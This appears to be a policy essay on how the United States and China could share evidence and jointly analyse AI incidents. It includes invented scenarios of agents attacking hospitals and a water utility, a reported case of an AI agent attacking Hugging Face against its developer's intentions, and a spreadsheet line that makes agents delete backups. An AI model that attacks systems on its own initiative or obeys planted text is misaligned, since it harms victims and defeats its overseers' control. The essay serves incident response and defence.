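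A break-in by an AI agent looks at first much like any other, so a Singaporean analyst could report it to CNCERT through an existing contact, perhaps on the same day. The analyst could send the attacking IP addresses and details of the software flaw, and CNCERT might block the traffic or warn a Chinese hosting company. This exchange of technical information would be one level above what the US-China channel promises. However, the teams could not explain why the model had attacked, or say on behalf of their governments whether somebody had ordered it to.

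## What each side fears to reveal, and what can be shared safely

A Singaporean analyst who tells CNCERT about an unpatched software flaw might be helping Chinese spies. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws that people disclose to the government. Chinese experts have their own reasons to be careful with Americans. The mistrust that both sides describe consists of at least four fears, some easier to deal with than others.

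### Four fears

One fear is that sharing evidence would reveal what a country can do or where it is weak. Even a small disclosure can be enough. *Topics for track IIs* gives the example of a developer mentioning that it has begun testing for a dangerous ability, which may lead listeners to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its models could now have that ability. A government that admits that the AI running its critical infrastructure is fragile also tells its rivals what they could attack.

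A former US official's remarks give some support to the Chinese version of this fear. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, was among the former officials who praised AI talks in July 2026. Chow quotes her asking whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". China also thinks it is behind, which makes openness less attractive. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in ChinaTalk, compares this to nuclear weapons, where China seems to want parity before it negotiates limits.

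Another fear is that an admission would bring blame or sanctions. On 8 September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The next day, China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

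This dispute would hinder an investigation. If Kimi K3 shut down a hospital, investigators would want Moonshot AI's training records, which could also show whether the company had copied Claude. The company might refuse to share them even if it had nothing to hide about the hospital. If the fault had come from Claude's answers, the records that proved it would also prove the distillation. A promise not to use incident evidence in trade cases would help only if Moonshot AI believed it.

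American companies have more to fear from their own courts and politicians. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and that some members of Congress want hearings. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against giving Chinese experts a frank account, because it might later turn up in an American lawsuit.

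Each side also expects the other to lie or delay. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) advises American officials to doubt that guardrails they cannot verify or enforce would restrain China. Kimmel points to the 2015 summit between Obama and Xi, where the two governments promised not to hack for trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent. American hawks add that long negotiations suit Beijing because nothing changes while the talks continue.

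Chinese officials remember May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Lim and Kok write that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. The United States later blamed outdated maps, and China rejected that explanation. China would likewise disbelieve an American claim that an AI agent had attacked a Chinese hospital by accident.

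Chinese testers now also have a technical reason to doubt the answers they get from American models. The three American agencies advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a Chinese laboratory sent thousands of requests to a closed American model to check for a fault, the company's systems might wrongly flag it as a distiller and give it altered answers without telling it, which would make its findings worthless. The company could avoid this by registering the laboratory's account beforehand, but the laboratory could not easily confirm that it was getting normal answers.

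Each side's last fear is that the other would use cooperation to slow it down. China's concern is mainly about chips. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly", and Kimmel thinks Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power or pause training as disguised containment. In the United States, Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September because "the Chinese won't pause". His worry has some basis, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the closed frontier, and a three-month halt to American development after an incident could erase the whole lead.

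Shortly before the September talks, Chinese state television called on the two sides to distinguish between "a genuine security threat and what is merely technological competition", and on Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress considers the second condition mostly met already, citing an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. That is rather generous, since the federal government's own scheme for frontier models is still secret. The first condition is more useful. An investigation limited to one hospital and one fault would give neither side much to use against the other's industry.

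Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system needs shared vulnerability more than strategic trust. That is probably right for notification, but joint analysis would also require each side to hand over evidence it could not take back.

### The argument against sharing evidence

A security official who opposes sharing evidence with a rival could argue as follows:

1. A useful analysis needs detailed evidence.
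2. Detailed evidence helps the rival to build stronger models or attack.
3. The harm from sharing is greater than the benefit of learning what happened.

All three premises are plausible for some kinds of information. The table below runs roughly from the least sensitive kind to the most sensitive.

| Information | Use to investigators | Possible gain for a rival | When to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
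| Warning signs, such as the attacker's internet addresses | Showing who else is affected | A hint of what the defenders can detect | At once |
| Test scores | Showing what the model can do | Little for a released model, much more for a secret one | At once for released models |
| Test methods | Repeating the other team's result | Ways to draw out a model's full ability | When the method is public |
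| Reproduction steps | Showing that the fault is real | A working attack | After the repair has reached users |
| Activity logs | Showing what the agent did and who asked for it | Training material, victims' data and defenders' methods | In extracts, or under supervision |
| Weights | Running the model again | The whole model | When the developer has published them |

The first premise is true of the question governments care about most, whether somebody ordered the attack, because nobody can answer it without the agent's instructions and log. But stopping the damage is more urgent, and the premise is false there, since a hospital can block an address without knowing why the agent attacked. Even where experts need detail, they may not need to keep a copy. They could read the log in a supervised room, or choose a test and watch the developer run it.

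The second premise is false for published weights, because the rival can already download them. It is true for reproduction steps until the fix has reached users, as Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3 on Firefox showed.

The risk of sharing logs is harder to judge. An agent's log contains much of the agent's reasoning, and the American agencies list extracting reasoning among the distillers' advanced tactics. But they also say that the six companies took billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, in millions of exchanges, and a log of one million tokens would be only 0.1% of one billion. The log might still be valuable for its size, because companies usually hide a model's full reasoning from customers. Investigators could reduce the risk by sharing only the steps around the break-in, though the other side would then wonder what they had cut.

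The third premise depends on the stakes, as the invented hospital example shows. Suppose the victim's government will retaliate whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than an accident. It initially puts the chance of an attack at 80%, so it would retaliate. In the example, trusted experts can reproduce the fault after 70% of accidents and 5% of attacks. If they reproduce it, the government's estimate drops to 22% and it holds back.

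An innocent government that opens its evidence therefore has a 70% chance of avoiding retaliation. If retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, it should accept up to 70 units of harm from lost secrets, while a guilty government should accept only five. If the experts fail to reproduce the fault, the innocent government is no more likely to face retaliation than before, because in this simple model the retaliation was coming anyway. Sharing a partial log or allowing a supervised test would seldom do a country close to 70% as much harm as a serious cyberattack or a military strike, but sharing the weights of its best secret model might.

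So the third premise is weakest in the most dangerous crisis, when an innocent government has the most to gain from being believed. It is stronger after something like the Medicare break-in, where nobody was threatening to retaliate and a company could lose secrets and gain little. But victims cannot treat an offer to share as proof of innocence, because a guilty government would then make the offer too.

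### The areas that Bucknall and colleagues examined

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar question about research. It uses four criteria: whether cooperation might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper applies these to model evaluations, verification (methods for checking claims about an AI system), protocols (agreed procedures and standards), and infrastructure (including shared software and computers).

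| Area | Advances abilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

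They concluded that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but did not advise against cooperating on the other two. A common definition of an AI incident and rules about who should report what to whom both belong under protocols, the safest area. Joint analysis of a real incident would be mostly evaluation, and would need access to models and logs that the paper treats as more sensitive.

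Their distinction between assessment and verification could make such an analysis easier. In an assessment, an outsider tries to find out what data a developer used to train a model. In verification, the developer claims, for example, that it trained the model on a particular set of data, and the outsider checks only that claim. American investigators could ask Moonshot AI to prove one fact about Kimi K3 instead of asking for all its records. Methods for verifying claims about large models are still immature, and a rival that helped build the checking software could try to plant a fault in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find faults.

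They also draw on two Cold War ideas. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so the host knew beforehand what the visitors could see. An agreed list of questions and tools would similarly let an AI laboratory know beforehand what its visitors could learn. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and making the Soviet arsenal safer also protected Americans.

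The Center for American Progress makes a similar case for publishing research on how to control AI, even if China publishes nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build the results into models that people download worldwide. The argument does not apply to every safety technique. *Topics for track IIs* warns that some techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make the model more useful to whoever has it.

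The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and left the benefits of each area for later work. All 22 were at Western institutions, so the paper is a better guide to Western fears than to Chinese ones. It also predates the distillation accusations and break-ins of 2026.

In a small poll by Kimmel, seven former American officials and six people from unofficial AI talks rated twelve subjects for US-China dialogue. The former officials thought only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software had a better than even chance of progress. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Across both groups, the risk from non-state actors was among the subjects rated highest for feasibility and value combined. Wang, in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, likewise expected talks to be more fruitful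 on fighting crime and terrorism than on defence. Criminal misuse of a published model would therefore be a sensible first case. But even repairing software together, which the former officials thought feasible, would face restrictions under Chinese law.

### Secrecy and export laws

Three Chinese authorities issued rules on software flaws in July 2021, and they took effect that September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). A company that learns of a flaw in its product must tell the industry ministry within two days, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists this deadline as current law. The rules also forbid giving details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, according to ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*.

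The researcher Dakota Cary told The World (2024) that the reports go from the ministry to an intermediate organisation whose members include the military and intelligence services. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, but Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says the American process for deciding generally favours disclosure. Recorded Future is a Western security company, so a Chinese official might not find its assessment reassuring.

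In the hospital example, suppose an engineer at Z.ai in Beijing worked out which flaw the agent had used. The engineer could tell the American company that made the hospital's software, but could not legally tell CAISI. The American company could then tell CAISI, so it would help for a joint team to include the software's maker. An American who told a Chinese software company about an unrepaired flaw could trigger the two-day deadline. It would be safer to share the steps for reproducing the flaw after it has been repaired. It is less clear whether the rules cover a weakness in a model, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards.

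Logs and training records fall under China's data laws. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) grades data by its importance and by the harm a leak could do to national security, among other things. Companies need a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. They also need official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A request from CAISI, which is neither, might therefore be easier to grant than one from the FBI.

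American law creates similar trouble. Export controls can apply when an American shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, even inside the United States. Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place* interprets the American cyber export rules as requiring a licence for work on disclosing flaws. A Chinese subsidiary of an American company could therefore need a licence from Washington before reporting a flaw to Beijing, with only two days to make the report. The rules have exceptions, including some for responding to cyber incidents, but someone would have to work out quickly whether they covered an investigation with Chinese officials. The controls can also change suddenly. In 2026, the US government applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which were off the market for weeks.

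| Legal limit | What it could stop | What would probably remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on software flaws | A Chinese engineer telling a Western institute about a new flaw | Telling the product's maker |
| China's data laws | A developer sending logs or training records abroad | Sending extracts that the authorities have cleared |
| US export controls | Showing a Chinese expert attack tools or the inner workings of a closed model | Working with published weights, code and papers |
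| US classification | Showing a secret test, such as the one under the June 2026 order, or its detailed results | Running a separate open test |

Both governments can approve exceptions, but a normal export licence takes weeks and a crisis may last only days. They could agree on a short list of items and clear them for sharing before any incident. The list might include internet addresses, file fingerprints and the steps in an agent's log that touch the victim's systems.

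### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

An exchange can end even if its subject is fairly safe. From the mid-1990s, scientists from America's three nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Chinese counterparts, including the institute that designs China's warheads. They discussed how to verify arms control agreements and how to protect nuclear material from theft. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking such material. Bucknall and colleagues would have classed most of this as verification or protocols.

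In May 1999, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs, including that of the W88. The exchanges stopped. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts, and no court convicted him of spying.

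The accusation of theft had some basis. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that China had obtained secret information by espionage, but they could not tell how much espionage had contributed compared with published sources, contacts between scientists and China's own work. The best-known evidence on the W88 was a Chinese document dated 1988, several years before the exchanges began. The exchanges ended in the scandal even though they could not have been the source of that leak.

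An exchange between CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could end the same way if the distillation dispute got worse, even if its staff had never handled a closed model. A joint record of every meeting and every file shared would at least let them answer an accusation. The weapons laboratories could not show that nothing secret had come up in conversation, because the visitors were meeting people who knew the secrets. AI testers avoid this problem if they work only with published models and tests, but not once they are joined by engineers from Anthropic or Moonshot AI, who know their companies' secrets and would have to take part after a serious incident. The damage may also last. China and the United States eventually cooperated on nuclear security again, but their joint training centre in Beijing did not open until 2016.

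### The WHO-China study

China, as the host, had nearly all the evidence for the World Health Organization's study of the origins of Covid-19. Under terms that the WHO and China agreed in 2020, Chinese scientists carried out the first studies. A joint team of 17 Chinese and 17 international experts then reviewed the results. The international members arrived in Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent two of their four weeks there in quarantine.

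The WHO team studying the origins of COVID-19 asked for the raw, anonymised records of the 174 patients known to have fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said they received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said that Chinese law prevented anyone from copying or photographing some of the data, but that the whole team had been able to see it in Wuhan. Two teams can therefore leave a supervised reading room disagreeing about what they saw, unless they have written down beforehand which records each may open and kept a list of those they opened.

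The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On the day it came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had not examined that possibility thoroughly enough. The same day, 14 governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, complained about delays and missing data. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later said his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory theory only if the report did not recommend specific further studies of it. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase. Four years later, a WHO advisory group said China still had not shared much of the information, including early genetic sequences, that the group needed to judge every theory.

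The two sides signed a common finding, so the study formally counted as joint analysis, but the international experts mostly reviewed what their hosts gave them and had to negotiate the conclusion. Many governments did not believe the result. A shorter report that listed the missing data and printed both sides' views might have been more convincing.

An incident with an open-weight model would put outsiders in a better position, because the developer's government could not withhold the weights or the traces on the victim's systems. The comparison is closer for an incident inside a Chinese company's laboratory or on its own service, and just as close for Chinese experts trying to learn why a closed American model had broken into a hospital in Wuhan.

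## How a joint finding could be reached, tested on three incidents

The experts who went to Wuhan were still negotiating over records and wording after their work had begun. Several researchers have proposed ways for the United States and China to settle such questions before an AI incident. None of the proposals covers a whole investigation, but parts of them can be combined.

### Four proposals

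In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, a written interview from shortly before the May 2026 summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings lists what he would share about attempted misuse: examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and types of attacker. In October he called this "selective sharing" and suggested beginning with public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Medicare break-in would be a suitable first case because an Australian minister has already released the emails.

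Information harmless enough to share seldom settles whether somebody ordered an attack. Sharing prompts can also do harm, because one that got past a model's safeguards may work for the next attacker. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, but not how they get models to disclose sensitive data. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes nontechnical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, as less likely to help Chinese developers. Governments that discussed only those subjects could agree on what to report, but not on how to rerun a model.

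Asia Society expects a more elaborate arrangement to develop over one to two years. Expert bodies would run technical channels for evaluating models, and national security and diplomatic offices would oversee them. The two governments would add narrow measures on risks they both recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The talks might also push China to concentrate its testing in a few CnAISDA members with real authority.

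The offices that oversee the testers could get them access to evidence, but any of those offices could also stop them. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, offer a partial answer in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They want civilian agencies to host the channel. The State Department would lead on the American side with CAISI's support, and the foreign ministry would work with the cyberspace administration on the Chinese side. A warning could then realistically reach technical staff without first going up the political chain, but a Chinese regulator would be very unlikely to release a company's log to Americans without asking someone senior.

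Someone would also have to write the shared criteria for warnings that Christopher LaRoche has called for. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national handling, and drafted some in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Elmgren and Koh would count an event if an AI system endangers life or property, for example through misuse or malfunction, and the danger requires an urgent, large-scale response. A hospital shutdown would qualify, but the Medicare break-in probably would not. Their definition would therefore keep alerts few but exclude some instructive cases.

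Any such criteria depend on facts that officials may not have in the first hours, including whether an AI agent was involved. Thresholds based on computing power avoid this problem. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that South Korean and Chinese documents both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations. Such a threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to watch, but a smaller model can also shut down a hospital. It would be better to base the criteria on visible damage and require only a suspicion that AI was involved.

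The fourth model is the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which the Chinese colonel Zhou Bo has praised. American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other so closely that the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The US navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The navies also agreed to report collisions to each other through naval attachés and to meet every year to review how the rules were working. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet.

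In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modeled on the 1998 US-China maritime agreement. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials and industry representatives would sit in its subgroups. The reviews come closest to a joint finding, because the same people could return to a case after tensions had eased.

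The comparison with ships is weakest on control, because a government can't give orders to an unknown person who has downloaded a model the way a navy can to its captains. The 1972 rules also had gaps where the two governments disagreed about the law. The rules applied to the high seas, and in February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow considered its own. The annual review is easier to copy than the rules for captains because it doesn't require control over whoever caused the incident.

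*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the planned dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals less opaque to each other. Sceptics see the lack of enforcement or verification as the main defect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to block their enforcement. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* relays the view of other critics, who expect Beijing to use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. To survive such objections, an arrangement should give each side something it can check at every stage, so that it still has something useful if the other side walks out.

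### One possible arrangement

The following sequence combines elements of these proposals with a standard method from cryptography. None of the researchers has proposed it in this form.

1. Each government names two technical contacts, two deputies, and an official who can approve the release of evidence. One of the contacts or deputies is always on call.
2. Either government can start the process with a short written message when serious damage is visible and an AI system may be involved. Both have agreed beforehand that a message is not an accusation and an answer is not an admission.
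3. Whoever holds the evidence makes a fixed copy, lists what it contains and what is missing, and sends the other side the copy's digital fingerprint.
4. The two teams agree on the model version, the harness settings, the number of runs, and what counts as reproducing the fault.
5. Each team runs the tests separately, in its own laboratory or, if the evidence can't travel, in a supervised room.
6. Each team seals its results, and they open them at the same time.
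7. The teams spend up to a day explaining any differences. They then give both governments a short statement of what they agree on, what they dispute, and which evidence neither team saw.

The fingerprint in the third step is a checksum. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A matching fingerprint therefore shows that a log has not changed since Tuesday noon, but not whether someone had falsified it before then.

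Unlike parallel analysis, this sequence requires the teams to explain their differences, but each team works alone until the results are open, which isn't the case in joint analysis under the aviation rules. The final statement would describe what the model did and under what conditions, without naming a culprit. Elmgren and Koh also want to keep attribution out of their channel, whereas Chan hopes a hotline could help clarify it. Leaving attribution out is probably wise, because if both teams find that a model does the same damage without being told to, each government can draw its own conclusion about blame.

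American and Soviet experts faced some of the same problems in arms control. According to Tech Policy Press, their countries collaborated on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. They had years to work these out, so the Western institutes and Chinese safety bodies should work out a method for AI tests before an emergency.

### Why the results are sealed

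Suppose the American team reported first and blamed the model's original weights. The Chinese team might come under pressure to report a different cause if it had found the same one, or might prefer to agree and end the matter if it had found nothing. Nobody could tell what it would have reported on its own.

To seal a result, a team writes it in a file, adds a long random number, and sends the other team the fingerprint of the whole file. When both fingerprints have arrived, the teams exchange the files, and each recalculates the other's fingerprint. If a team had rewritten its result after reading the other's, the file would no longer match the fingerprint it had sent. The random number is needed because there may be only four or five likely conclusions. Without it, the other team could compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matched.

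Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence when they work independently. As an invented example, suppose an incident has four possible causes, and each team finds the right one 70% of the time and picks each wrong one 10% of the time. If the teams work independently, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both pick the same wrong cause in 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3%. When they agree, they are therefore right in 49 out of 52 cases, or about 94%. If the second team copies the first, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time, the same as one team alone.

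The 94% figure holds only if the teams make different mistakes. Under a common method, they could easily use the same faulty harness and might then reach the same wrong answer. Each team should therefore also run a few tests with its own software. Sealing also can't stop a government from ordering its team to lie from the start, though the team would have to lie without knowing what the other had found. And a team could refuse to open its file after reading the other's, unless both had deposited copies with someone else beforehand.

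### Singapore as host

To prevent a dispute like the one in Wuhan, Singapore could hold these copies, provide a supervised room with computers that neither side controls, and log which records each team opens. It belongs to the network and has also worked with Chinese testers. Unofficial talks already take place in third countries. According to DefenseScoop, American and Chinese AI experts held a closed meeting in Thailand in May 2024.

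Beijing might object that Singapore is part of a network that excludes China, and Washington might worry about how well Singapore could protect an American company's log. Giving the host no vote on the findings would reduce both concerns. The two governments could instead choose Switzerland, where they held their 2024 talks.

A neutral room would not remove the legal obstacles. A Chinese company sending a log to Singapore would still be sending data abroad, and an American company would still need to check the export rules before showing its model to Chinese experts there. A team from Washington would also need about a day to get there, so each government could keep two testers in Singapore or use embassy staff to supervise the room. If the model's weights are published, the teams can work from their own countries.

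### Three invented incidents

The three cases below are invented, though each has real parallels.

| Incident | Evidence within easy reach | Evidence someone must release | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese open-weight model shuts down European hospitals | Published weights, traces in the hospitals | The attacker's server, training records | Prosecutors and hospitals in Europe, the developer and its regulator in China |
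| A Chinese company's closed agent breaks into an American water utility | Traces in the utility | The agent's log and instructions, the model, training records | The company, its regulator and probably security officials in China, American investigators for the traces |
| Models from three countries share a flaw | Two sets of published weights, the text that triggers the flaw | The closed model, training records | Each developer |

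### Hospitals in Rotterdam and Ghent

At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, hospitals in Rotterdam and Ghent lose access to their patient records in an attack by an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that such models, including GLM 5.2, are easier to modify and turn into weapons.

| Hours after the attack | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Dutch and Belgian response teams block the attacking addresses and trace them to a hosting company in Frankfurt |
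| 6–12 | German prosecutors order the company to preserve the server, which contains the agent's log, its instructions and its copy of the model |
| 12–18 | The copy's fingerprint does not match the published weights, so someone has altered the model |
| 18–24 | European and Chinese testers agree on a method and on 29 runs each for the original and the altered copy |
| 24–48 | Both teams run the tests |
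| 48–72 | They open their results, explain the differences and write the statement |

The test schedule is feasible if a run takes four hours and a laboratory can do ten at once. Each model then needs three batches, or 12 hours. A fault that occurs in fewer than one run in ten would take longer to find.

The Dutch government has no incident channel of its own, so it would first have to find a contact in Beijing. Britain would have a slightly easier start, since Elmgren and Koh mention a China-UK dialogue on AI whose Chinese co-chair, Sun Xiaobo, coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry. But Sun is a diplomat in charge of arms control, so he would still need to find the testers.

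European reporting rules would probably not help in time. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form they can use. The EU's code of practice requires the first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even a two-day report would arrive only when the tests were ending, and the developer of a downloaded model might have little to report.

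The process would most likely stall over access to the instructions on the server. They are evidence in a criminal case and may identify a suspect, so German prosecutors might refuse to send them to Beijing. Prosecutors could let a Chinese expert read the instructions in Frankfurt, or release a copy with names and addresses removed. If they did neither, the Chinese team would have to guess what the attacker had asked for, so a failed test would mean very little.

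A smaller finding would still be useful. European institutes could test the original and altered copies on their own, and Chinese testers could check the findings about the published weights. If the original almost never attacked and the altered copy usually did, both sides could agree that the alteration caused the difference. This would clear the developer of releasing a model with that fault, and hospitals would know that the published model was unlikely to attack them by itself. It wouldn't clear the Chinese state, because its hackers can download and alter a model like anyone else.

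### A water utility in Ohio

In one hypothetical incident, an AI agent that a Chinese company runs on its own servers breaks into a water utility in Ohio. Staff switch the pumps to manual control. Three hours later, American investigators trace the connection to a cloud provider in Shanghai, and the intrusion looks just like state hacking. The company had given the agent an ordinary research task and has not yet noticed what it did. This scenario closely resembles the incident at Hugging Face, which IAPS, Elmgren and Koh's institute, calls the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions.

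The United States sends an alert at hour five, with a fingerprint of the utility's records but not the records themselves. The Chinese contact has to find the company, and the company has to find the right log. Anthropic's search for such cases covered hundreds of millions of transcripts. The Chinese company would have the exact time and the utility's internet address, so it might find the log within a day.

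By hour 30, Beijing could reply that the company had stopped the agent and preserved its log, and could attach the log's fingerprint. Officials should find the fingerprint much easier to approve than the log itself, because it reveals nothing about the log's contents. They might still hesitate, because once they had sent the fingerprint, they could not produce a different version of the log without being caught.

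The Chinese team must send its fingerprint of the log before it sees the utility's records. If it later releases the log, and the log lists the same commands at the same seconds as those records, it is unlikely that anyone invented the log afterwards. The match would not show who gave the order, because a guilty government would have the genuine log and could change just the instructions at the top before taking the fingerprint. To check the instructions, the teams would have to give them to the same agent in a simulated water utility, perhaps in Singapore, and see whether it broke in again.

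The arrangement would probably stall before that test. The company could refuse, the regulator could treat the log as important data, and security officials could object to showing Americans an unreleased model. If the agent had used an unknown software flaw, Chinese law would also limit whom the company's engineers could tell. American investigators might also hesitate to hand over records that show how they detect intruders.

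Without the log, the Americans would have a notification, confirmation that the agent had stopped, perhaps the details they needed to protect other utilities, and a fingerprint. That would be better than a bare denial, because Beijing would have committed itself to one version of the evidence. But it would not settle the question of intent, and an American president who already suspected an attack might not be convinced.

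A closed American agent in a Hangzhou bank's network would cause the same problem in reverse. CAISI could ask the developer for the log but not demand it, and the developer's lawyers would worry about lawsuits and export controls. Chinese officials might get a fingerprint from Washington as quickly as American officials would get one from Beijing, and then wait just as long for the file.

### A flaw in models from three countries

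In the last case, Singaporean testers find that a certain line of text in a spreadsheet makes agents delete a company's backups. The text works on a Chinese and a French open-weight model and on a closed American one. Three companies have already lost data. No government is under suspicion, so officials would have less to fear from talking to each other.

Secrecy is still a problem, because anyone who has the line of text can use it to attack the models. The Singaporean testers could give it to the three developers at once and send the two governments only a description and a fingerprint. If China's rules on software flaws cover the attack, the Chinese developer would have to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The developers could add a filter to their own services within hours, but copies of the open-weight models would remain vulnerable until the people running them installed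 a filter too, and some never would.

To find the cause, the testers would run each model in two harnesses. If agents deleted the backups in one harness but not the other, regardless of the model they used, the cause would be in the harness. If agents using the same models deleted them in both, the cause would probably be in the models' training. The American developer would have to test its closed model itself or let outsiders send requests to the model.

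Some evidence suggests that American and Chinese testers could reach similar results on dangerous behaviour. Singer reports that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has built its own evaluations of extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. This is encouraging, but it does not test the arrangement, because the laboratory and Anthropic were not working to a shared method.

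Agreement would be hardest if the flaw came from training. The three models might have learned it from the same public text, or the Chinese model might have learned it from the American one's answers. The second finding would support Washington's accusation of distillation, so a Chinese team could hardly sign it. The teams could instead publish a list of affected versions and a working filter, and record the flaw's origin as disputed. That would give anyone running the models most of what they needed. A case like this would be the best one to try first.

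### What has to exist before a crisis

All three cases depend on preparations that take longer than the crisis. The first is a list of people to call and a line they can use at short notice. Elmgren and Koh write that officials must give 48 hours' notice for a call on the US-China military line. In that time, the teams in the hospital case would already have finished their tests.

The governments also need a standard form for the first message. IAPS has proposed a text template for serious incidents, with examples of when to use it. ISO/IEC 25870, a draft international standard that sets out the minimum facts an AI incident report should contain, might be a more neutral starting point. Two rival governments may find it easier to adopt a form that neither of them wrote. According to NIST, the draft also deliberately leaves open who should run a reporting system.

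A government can't warn others about an incident that its own companies have not reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. China could also build on its emergency system, which by law has four phases: preparation, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has applied these phases to AI. Elmgren and Koh note that China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese officials could therefore handle a foreign alert under an existing procedure, once someone had decided which office receives it.

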